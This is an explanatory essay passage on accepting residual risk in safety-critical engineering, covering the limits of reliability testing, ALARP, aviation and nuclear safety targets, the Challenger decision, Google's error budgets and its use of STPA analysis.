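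Some aircraft equipment must fail no more than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing, the tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years, and a single failure would make the test even longer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule is pessimistic, and that combining the limits for several parts makes the result more pessimistic still. A less cautious formula would shorten the test, but not by enough to make it practical.

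Butler and Finelli of NASA asked whether any statistical method could avoid this problem. They considered a flight-control program that is allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

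Butler and Finelli then considered repairing each bug as it appears and predicting future reliability from the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the first six bugs were removed. They extended the trend for that program and five others until the predictions met the requirement. Finding the last bug alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, and this assumes that the trend holds far beyond what anyone has observed.

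Running several versions of a program and taking the majority output does not solve the problem either. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. Two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent, but if not, the chance of a joint failure in any hour could be as high as about one in a hundred. To rule this out, a tester would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

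This argument is strongest for systems that work continuously. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives only one input a day, and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million years. A flight-control computer takes about ten inputs every second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. The tester also has to know the right answer to every input. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checked the answers were correct.

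In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from another direction. They asked what someone who starts out knowing nothing about a program should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without failing. With their way of representing ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours in a test without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Someone could conclude from this test that the program will last a million hours only if they believed it before the test.

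A company might justify that belief by pointing to its good record with the same development method. But if all eight of its earlier products succeeded, the same kind of reasoning gives the ninth only a 90% chance. Even that figure is generous, because usually nobody knows whether the first eight met such a strict target.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification. But the proof may contain a mistake, or the specification may be wrong about the world, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander. Combining such a proof with other evidence increases confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest targets would need.

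Such reliable systems can exist. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly had at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this because very many switches had been in use, and a manufacturer has no such record when it starts selling a new product.

### Design rules in place of a measured rate

Industries that cannot measure the failure rate they require mostly regulate how engineers build the system. The civil avionics guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no method of estimating them gave results that certifiers could trust. Instead, developers had to follow good practice and document their work. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice does not show whether the system meets the required failure rate.

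IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also prescribes stricter practices for more critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognizing that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that people who relied on the standard still could not agree on what following it showed about a system's reliability. The industry also did not collect basic evidence, such as how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false.

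This is a serious gap, because the practices are expensive and may be providing less safety than their users think. But it does not show that they are useless. A rule that makes programmers check every branch of their code will probably catch some faults, even if nobody can calculate its effect on failures per billion hours.

Another response is to make the system simple enough to analyze. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can calculate reliability accurately only if few components interact and their interactions follow simple patterns. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend changing trusted designs in small steps and keeping safety functions separate from everything else. These measures reduce performance. Some spacecraft, for instance, carried old computers with little memory, partly because certifying newer ones took so long.

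Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. A tester could demonstrate that rate with about 30,000 successful trials. But the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in every ten million times it was needed. Separate mechanisms would therefore have to reduce the risk by a further factor of 1,000, and multiplying the two figures is valid only if those mechanisms do not fail for the same reasons as the software.

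Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, and neither appealed to them. One was to relax the reliability requirement to a level that can be tested, and the other was to stop claiming to have measured reliability. Littlewood and Strigini are more willing to relax the requirement, at least for the first years of a system's use, when it has no operating record. They would present this openly as a decision about how much risk is acceptable, because technical evidence cannot settle that question.

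## Accepting residual risk where lives are at stake

Several dangerous industries already accept some risk of death openly. Their regulators have written down the highest probability of death they allow for a worker, a passenger or a neighbor of a power station, and who has the authority to accept that risk.

### Having a risk and accepting one

A company can have a residual risk without knowing it. To accept the risk, someone with the authority to say no must look at the evidence, decide to go ahead, and record the decision and the reasons for it. Suppose a valve at a chemical plant is corroding and nobody has inspected it. The plant has a risk that nobody has accepted yet. If the plant manager reads an inspection report and signs a note that lets the valve stay in use until the June shutdown, she has accepted the risk. Anyone who disagrees can see from the note whom to ask and when the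 permission expires.

A 1954 law required American nuclear regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, officials who licensed a reactor implicitly accepted a residual risk that nobody had quantified. They had no method for quantifying it until a large study of reactor accidents appeared in October 1975. Until then, engineers made worst-case assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and designed reactors to handle them.

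British regulators sort risks into three groups. A company may not normally impose an unacceptable risk, whatever the benefit. An acceptable risk is so small that people hardly think about it, and inspectors seldom ask anyone to reduce it further. A tolerable risk falls between these two, and people put up with it to get a benefit, as long as someone controls it and keeps looking for ways to reduce it. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the same groups to risks that nobody can quantify.

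This use of "tolerable" is fairly recent. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. In its published response, HSE described both the attitude and the word as new.

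### The British rule: as low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts settled what this means in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after a miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine, and lost. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave it in place only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before an accident and must prove the disproportion.

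HSE adds limits on the yearly risk of death. A worker's risk should not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the risk that a company imposes on a member of the public should not exceed 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both groups. Between that level and the limit, the company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 because that was roughly the risk already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. Risktec considers the limit quite lenient for oil, gas and petrochemical sites, where typical risks are lower. Such a site can easily meet the limit and still break the law by leaving out a cheap safeguard.

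An invented example shows how the rule works. A chemical plant has twenty operators who work in four shifts of five. The company estimates that a certain tank will explode once in 5,000 years and kill the whole shift, which is an average of 0.001 deaths a year. Each operator's yearly risk from the tank is therefore 1 in 20,000, which is tolerable if it is ALARP. An automatic shut-off valve would prevent 90% of these explosions, and the plant has 25 years left to run:

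deaths avoided = 0.001 × 0.9 × 25 = 0.0225

If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly what the British government uses for road schemes, the valve is worth £45,000 but costs £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP requires the company to install it unless the cost is grossly more than the benefit. HSE sets no single ratio, though at the Sizewell B inquiry it suggested that costs of up to three times the benefit could be reasonable for risks to workers. The valve costs 2.2 times its benefit, so the company should install it.

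Each operator's risk is now 1 in 200,000. A blast-proof control room would remove this remaining risk, preventing another 0.0025 deaths over 25 years, which is worth £5,000. It would cost £400,000, or 80 times its benefit, so the company can leave the risk in place and record why. (A full calculation would also count injuries and damage.) This conclusion depends on the estimate of one explosion in 5,000 years. If explosions were about 27 times as likely, the control room would cost only three times its benefit. An error of that size is quite possible for an event that nobody at the plant has ever seen.

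Companies can also make a cost-benefit calculation look better by moving a risk to someone else. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of one large tank. This makes the neighbors safer but puts the workers who change the drums in more danger, and the company has to count that added danger against the benefit.

Most employers never make such calculations. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves detailed demonstrations for unusual work, where no good practice exists yet, and for places where a disaster could happen, such as petrochemical and nuclear sites. Elsewhere, following established good practice is normally enough.

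The limits began with nuclear power, and HSE extended them to other industries in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which remains part of its guidance. None of the more than 150 responses to the draft identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. Practitioners have since found many difficulties in how people use them, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. For instance, people can easily compare one hazard with the whole limit, although the limit covers everything at work that could kill a person. The operators in the example may face a dozen other hazards.

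### Aviation: one in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators set the permitted probability of a failure according to the harm it would do. The current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced a version from 1988. The FAA uses the term "failure condition" for a dangerous state of the aircraft, whatever its cause, such as the loss of all pitch control.

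| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

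The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation that British officials made around the time of Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours, and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. A new aircraft should therefore have at most one such accident in 10 million hours from its systems. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each a hundredth of the allowance:

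1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. A failure condition that exactly meets the target has about a 7% chance of occurring in that time. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" condition, one not expected to occur during the life of the whole fleet. But if a hundred conditions each exactly met the target, the fleet would suffer an average of 7.5 catastrophes. The target therefore only makes sense if most conditions are much rarer than it permits.

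The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft were acceptably safe in service, which it attributes to the figures and the design rules together. The most important rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The narrow exceptions are failures that are physically implausible or matter only in extremely rare conditions. A manufacturer also cannot rely on a calculation of one in a billion if experience suggests the failure can happen. Since nobody can test for such a rate, these rules probably protect passengers more than the figure does.

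For some emergency equipment, including the lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability. Evacuations differ so much that it could not define scenarios for judging this equipment.

### Nuclear power: a tenth of one percent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor core melted. Its advisory committee proposed a first set in 1980. Under these goals, a plant should spend up to $1 million to avert a later death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an immediate one. The goals also gave extra weight to accidents that would kill many people at once.

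After a trial period, the Commission adopted a simpler policy in 1986. People near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other ways to generate electricity. It added two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
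- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

About one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, so the first objective works out to about one in two million. About one in 500 dies of cancer, so the second works out to about one in 500,000. Tying the objectives to everyday risks makes them easy to explain, but it also means that if more Americans died on the roads, reactors could become more dangerous and still meet the first objective.

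The final policy left out the price for safety. The advisory committee had worried that cost-benefit calculations would dominate safety decisions, when they should be only one part of a judgment. The Commission also left out the limit it had used in the trial, one core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 95 reactors in the country, that limit would have allowed roughly one core melt a century. The Commission instead said it would seek reasonable assurance that severe core damage would not occur at any American plant.

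The goals do not replace the detailed regulations, and the NRC cannot grant or refuse a license based on them alone. In 1987 the Commission agreed with its advisory committee that staff should use the goals to judge whether the regulations are adequate, not to judge particular plants. People who live near a reactor therefore cannot cite the 0.1% as a guarantee.

The 1986 goals still stand, but a related American rule may soon disappear. For about fifty years, anyone who handled radioactive materials has had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) as well as below fixed limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the limits (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Sites would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said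 that the change removes ambiguity and does not lower safety standards. An executive order had criticized the scientific model behind the radiation rules, but the proposal upholds that model, according to Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. Final rules under the order are due in November 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

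If the rule takes effect, records of workers' doses should eventually show how much ALARA had been lowering them. Doses may hardly change, because sites have already paid for shielding and trained their staff. They could also rise gradually, since a site well below the limit would have less reason to spend money on reducing them further.

### How these rules differ from an error budget

| | Error budget for a website | ALARP at a factory | Aircraft certification | Nuclear safety goals |
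| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the risk? | Customers and the company | Workers and neighbors | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | People who live near the plant |
| Who gains? | The company, and customers who want new features | The company, its customers, and workers through wages | Airlines, manufacturers and passengers | The plant's owner and everyone who uses its electricity |
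| Who decides? | Product managers, with the engineers' agreement | The company, subject to inspectors and courts | The regulator | The regulator |
| Can compensation make up for a failure? | Usually | Not to the dead | Not to the dead | Not to the dead |

The ticket company's customers can get a refund, and they can respond to a poor record by buying from someone else next time. These remedies are much of the moral case for letting the company set the target behind its own error budget. A family downwind of a reactor may gain little from it beyond what everyone on the grid gains, and cannot easily move away. That is a good reason for someone other than the owner to set the limit, and for Layfield to want the public involved.

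A team at Google with most of its error budget left should probably be releasing faster, but an unused allowance doesn't justify taking more risk where lives are at stake. A factory whose operators face a tenth of the permitted risk may not use up the remainder, and must still install any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The aviation figures also don't allow an airline to take more chances because it has flown for twenty years without a crash.

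Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* concludes that the company can use error budgets because, for most of its products, lives are "not directly at risk if something goes wrong." Where people could die, the chapter recommends a more conservative approach. It draws on interviews with a dozen Google employees about earlier jobs in fields such as nuclear power, military aircraft, medical devices and lifeguarding. The interviews are personal recollections, some of them about jobs that ended years earlier, but the conclusion deserves some weight because Google is describing the limits of its own method.

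Nuclear regulators tolerate a small risk and have published how small, though the same chapter describes the industry as having "zero tolerance" for failure. The phrase may fairly describe how people at a plant talk and behave. The regulators differ from Google mainly in how low they set the acceptable risk and in what they demand from a company that has reached that level.

### Challenger: how acceptance can drift

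The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber sealing rings, the second as a backup, and on that unusually cold morning both rings in this joint failed.

NASA had known for years that the rings suffered damage. The design allowed for none, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They ran tests, concluded that a ring would still seal with considerably more damage, and recommended that flights continue. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed what followed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers repeatedly found damage, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it, and judged it to be within the margin their tests had established. Managers then formally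 accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance became part of the evidence for the next, until the engineers expected some erosion and worried only when it exceeded their predictions.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that NASA's managers had followed the rules, and that this was what made the case so disturbing. Many people had believed that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. The case is evidence against the view that a recorded decision by someone with authority is enough, because NASA had many such decisions.

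The safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the engineers were right, the chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last would succeed was 0.99^24, or about 79%, so the record was only weak evidence against their estimate. By the rule that Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons, 24 successes show only that the risk is probably below 1 in 8.

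On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F, the coldest at which a shuttle had launched. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which included launches in both warm and cold weather. When the commission included the undamaged flights, the link between cold and damage was much clearer. All four launches with joints colder than 65°F had damaged rings, compared with three of the roughly twenty warmer ones.

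Vaughan's critics doubt that the danger had come to seem normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, clearly did not see the damage as routine, since he warned in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. Yet Thiokol kept approving its boosters for flight for the rest of that year, so his warning did not change what the company accepted. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan overstated the role of culture relative to power. On his reading, managers under pressure to launch overruled engineers who knew better. Vaughan's account better fits the years of routine approvals, but Perrow's better fits the teleconference that followed.

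Vaughan's concept of normalized deviance can also be criticized as hindsight. Every complicated aircraft or spacecraft flies with known defects, and most of those defects never hurt anyone. If we apply the term only after a disaster, it doesn't help a manager decide which of several hundred defects to fix first. But a manager could check beforehand whether the team changed its definition of acceptable damage after finding damage. The shuttle's booster joint would have failed that test in 1981. That result would not have proved the joint unsafe, but it would have been a reason to ask for approval from people who had not designed it.

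A limit fixed in advance might have helped, but only if the people who wanted to launch could not lift it. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of the O-rings, but the manager of the booster project waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's. The trading firm in Google's chapter had a stricter arrangement, in which a separate team watched the traders and shut the system down if anything abnormal happened. Only that team could restart it, however much money the traders were losing.

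The burden of proof also matters. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a cold launch would be unsafe, and they could not do so with the data they had. Under the rule in *Edwards*, those who wanted to launch would have had to show that waiting for a warmer day was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A delay of a day or two could hardly have met that standard.

An independent team with the power to stop a launch would have been useful whichever sociologist is right, since it would neither have shared the engineers' habits nor answered to the managers. But such a team also needs protection. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts, after accepting for years that foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the spacecraft. The investigators recommended an independent authority over technical requirements and all waivers to them, seventeen years after the first accident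 had shown the need for one.

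## Losses that must never happen

Ben Treynor Sloss, who introduced the error budget at Google, no longer thinks every kind of failure should have one. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that the company's products now have losses that must never occur, or "error budgets of zero", such as privacy breaches and data loss. Error budgets had worked well for Google's older products, which were mostly web services that kept no data from one request to the next. A user can rerun a failed search, but retrying does not help when a storage service has lost the only copy of someone's photographs.

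### Why a rate is the wrong measure

An error budget only works for failures that a company can add up and compare, so it does not work for privacy breaches like the leaked contacts in Google's address book example. A breach also cannot be undone. If a release lets strangers read the travel histories of 200 customers, the ticket company can fix the bug within minutes, but it cannot make the strangers forget what they read, and one of the customers may be hiding from a violent former husband.

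Freezing releases, the usual response to an exceeded error budget, does not work either. With a budget of zero, the first leak would stop releases permanently, unless the count restarted each quarter, in which case the leak would no longer count once the next quarter began.

A low rate can also hide how much risk builds up over time. If a loss has probability p in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one loss in n periods is:

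1 − (1 − p)^n

A loss with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 39% chance of happening at least once in 50 years (1 − 0.99^50), and a 63% chance in a century. To keep the risk over 50 years below 1%, a company would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 5,000.

The same formula applies to anything a company does repeatedly. Suppose the ticket company releases software ten times every working day, or 2,500 times a year, and each release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing customers' records. The chance of at least one exposure is then about 2.5% in a year and 22% in ten years. A reviewer who considers each release separately could reasonably approve every one.

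A company expects to have many failures that it can repair, so it mainly wants to know how many. The chance of having at least one matters most when a single failure would end the activity. If the ticket company has a 1% yearly risk of destroying all its records and backups, and could not survive that, it has a 39% chance of closing within 50 years. It would then also lose any later earnings.

People can't use trial and error to learn how to prevent a loss that must never happen. *Organizing for Reliability* says that organization theorists had assumed groups learn by trial and error, so they became curious about groups in which "the first error was the last trial". An error budget also relies on trial and error, since a team sets a target, misses it and adjusts.

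The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If the company starts at 1% and halves the risk every year, the total stays below 2% however long it continues. A brief risk can therefore be acceptable when a permanent one of the same size would not be. The formula also assumes that p is known. If the yearly risk is thought equally likely to be 2% or zero, the probability of a loss within 50 years is 32%, which is lower than the 39% for a known yearly risk of 1% but still high.

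### Accidents as a control problem

If engineers cannot wait for losses and count them, they have to look for the conditions that would lead to one. Google has adopted Nancy Leveson's model for this, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

Engineers usually explain an accident as a chain of events, such as a bug and a weak traffic limit that together took thousands of servers offline. They then try to break the chain by fixing the bug or adding spare servers. Falzone and Treynor Sloss agree that this works up to a point, but note that the start of the chain is arbitrary. The chain could start when the servers went down, when someone changed the limit, when someone wrote the bug, or when someone first automated the maintenance work.

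Some accidents, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, involve no failed part. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes another, in which rental cars brought the ferries in Washington State to a standstill one day. To prevent theft, a rental company had installed a device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

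In Leveson's model, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, gives commands to a process. It needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process's current state, and feedback to keep that model accurate. If the thermometer in a hot room wrongly reads 10°C, the thermostat will keep the boiler running, even though the thermostat and the boiler both work.

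STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems in advance. It has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. They list the commands that could be unsafe, and when.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

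A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. In Leveson and Thomas's example, engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. They therefore treat the escape as the hazard to prevent, even though the wind might blow the material out to sea and no loss would follow.

### Google's quota incident

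Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain the method with a 2021 outage. Google gives some of its internal software a quota of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota to avoid wasting the spare capacity.

The loss to prevent is an outage of an important service, and the hazard is that the service has too little capacity or soon will. The rightsizer is the controller, which sends commands to the quota system. The quota system reports back how much each service is using.

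STPA recognizes four kinds of unsafe command. The second example in this table is Google's, and the others are invented.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example for the quota rightsizer |
| --- | --- |
| A necessary command is missing | It does not cancel a planned cut when usage rises |
| The command is wrong or inadequate | It cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It cuts a quota just before a predictable rush |
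| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | It keeps cutting after usage has stopped falling |

The analysts then ask how the rightsizer could cut a quota too far. Its own logic could be faulty, or it could receive wrong feedback or none. The quota system could also fail to receive a command, or mishandle one. Google's engineers had worked hard on the logic for adjusting quotas, but they understood the feedback less well. The usage figure came from a complicated calculation that combined data from several collectors. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would cut the quota below what the service needed, even if its own logic was correct.

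In 2021, Google's quota rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. Google's software held such cuts for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it sent no notice that a cut was pending. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident, with a 30-day wait and indicators of the coming cut that no engineer was watching.

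The system was in a hazardous state for all of those weeks, even though every request succeeded. An error budget would not have revealed this, because it counts only losses. Klein (2025), a Google reliability engineer, writes in his training slides that "Hazard states give you time". That time helps only if somebody is looking for those states.

Google could repair the outage, so the incident illustrates the method better than it illustrates a budget of zero. But a program with the same design could do permanent harm if it wrongly classified data as unused and deleted it after a month without warning. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also do not say whether Google analyzed the rightsizer before or after the outage, so the case does not show that STPA would have predicted it.

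### The evidence that the method works

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has analyzed some of its most complex systems and each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. The analysts found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to losses, and engineers addressed them with quick fixes and redesign. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, claims that the method has prevented major incidents.

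The most detailed example comes from a Google podcast, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Klein's colleagues were designing software to show closed roads on Google Maps. It would regularly receive a file of all current closures, compare it with the previous file, and add whatever was new. Everyone who reviewed the design approved it. Then the team asked how a closure could fail to appear, and found that the software treated the previous file as a record of what was on the map. If an attempt to add a closure failed, the closure would still be in both files at the next comparison, so the software would see no change and never add it. Google Maps could then send drivers down a road closed for a parade, even if Google had known about the parade for months. In about 27 hours of work, five engineers found seven such flaws and fixed them by editing the design document, since they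 had not yet built anything.

That is not much time to find seven flaws, but all of this evidence comes from Google, and mostly from people who promote the method there. They do not report how many of the scenarios would ever have happened, or what the same engineers would have found in 27 more hours of ordinary review. Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. They also report cases in which the analysts had not heard about a past accident, and only those who used STPA found its cause. A blind test like that is much better evidence than a list of flaws, but the handbook gives no details of the tests, and Leveson and Thomas are the method's main advocates.

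On the blog Entropic Thoughts, an outsider applied STPA to an outage at Amazon's cloud service and concluded that it would have revealed the problems beforehand. The writer admits that almost any problem looks obvious once someone has explained it, so this result is weak evidence for STPA.

In June 2025, about six months after Falzone and Treynor Sloss published their article, a fault in quota-checking code disrupted dozens of Google Cloud services. Google had installed the code two weeks earlier, without error handling or a flag to switch it off. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares it to a land mine, because the gradual release never ran the faulty part. A routine policy update later triggered it. The outage counts against STPA only if Google had used the method to analyze that system, which is not clear. But it was another hazard that went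 unnoticed for weeks, at a company that had been teaching STPA since 2021.

STPA can only help if someone analyzes the system, and its use has spread slowly. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, credit one engineer with analyzing dozens of critical systems in five years. But Holthaus reports that only about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop attended, and that most workshop attendees did not go on to analyze their own systems.

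### What a budget of zero can mean

Setting a target of zero losses does not make the risk zero. In the podcast, Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer, says that no loss of data privacy or data integrity is acceptable. Klein then says that Google usually performs only about 20% of a full analysis, because that much already finds so many problems. Google also chooses which problems to fix partly by cost, he explains, and perhaps 20% of the cost would remove 80% of the problems. Snover describes the researchers at MIT, where the method began, as "sort of absolutists" who expect the designer of a nuclear plant to solve every problem. He says this does not work for commercial software.

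He may be right, but a company that knowingly leaves some of the problems unfixed has accepted a risk, even if it calls its budget zero. Klein avoids estimating probabilities because they are hard to get right without many samples. Instead, he considers how many ways a loss could occur and what it would cost to prevent. This is practical, but one likely path to a loss can be more dangerous than ten unlikely ones.

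Still, with a budget of zero, a team that has gone a year without a leak has no unused allowance to spend on a riskier launch. It also has to act on a hazard before anyone gets hurt, instead of waiting for failures to add up. The British ALARP rule has a similar effect.

People may mistake the target of zero risk for the actual risk. If the official risk is zero, no manager has to formally accept the risk that remains, and nobody outside the team can ask whether it is too high. A company could avoid this by keeping zero as its goal while recording its best estimate of the remaining risk and who accepted it.

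Leveson does not promise zero losses either. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write that the surest way to keep a chemical plant from poisoning anyone is not to build it. The only organization they know of that clearly succeeded in putting safety above everything else is the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which tries to keep submarines from flooding. The program had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to hull failure.

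SUBSAFE has advantages that most companies lack. It concentrates on one danger. Safety rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals, because a flooded submarine cannot carry out its mission. The Navy also has no competitors that could put it out of business. Even so, 45 years without a loss show only that the yearly risk is probably below about 1 in 15, by the rule that Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons. The engineers' knowledge of submarines may justify more confidence than the record alone.

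### Whether accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow, who criticized Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, doubted that some technologies could ever be safe enough. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the Three Mile Island accident. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of it: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

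Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra safeguards may not help, because they make the system more complex and encourage people to take more risks. For example, managers were more willing to launch Challenger in the cold because each joint had a second sealing ring.

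Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues concluded that an organization with the right habits could avoid the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as US air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. In these "high reliability organizations" they found great technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let the people closest to a problem make decisions. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier could stop a landing, and at least three people shared control over setting the gear that catches the aircraft.

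The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the safety record of nuclear weapons. The record seemed to count against Perrow, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. But Sagan found a long series of alarming near misses and sided with Perrow. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses could be evidence of either luck or effective safeguards.

The clean record cannot settle this, because even if the risk of an accidental detonation had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 55% chance of none in 60 years. The near misses are more informative, but only if we know what stopped each one. If the first of five safeguards stopped it, the system was probably working well. If the first four failed, or only chance prevented an accident, Perrow's view looks much stronger.

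Leveson and colleagues criticize both camps. Perrow rated whole industries by how complex and tightly coupled they are, but his ratings do not match their accident records. He rated aircraft among the highest, but airliners rarely crash. He rated mining and manufacturing lower, yet mines, refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems by how often they failed, which would make his argument circular.

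They also point out that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and required enough distance between aircraft to leave time to correct a mistake. Removing a hazard is also usually cheaper and more effective than adding safeguards against it. For example, if the ticket company deletes each travel history after the trip, it cannot leak old ones.

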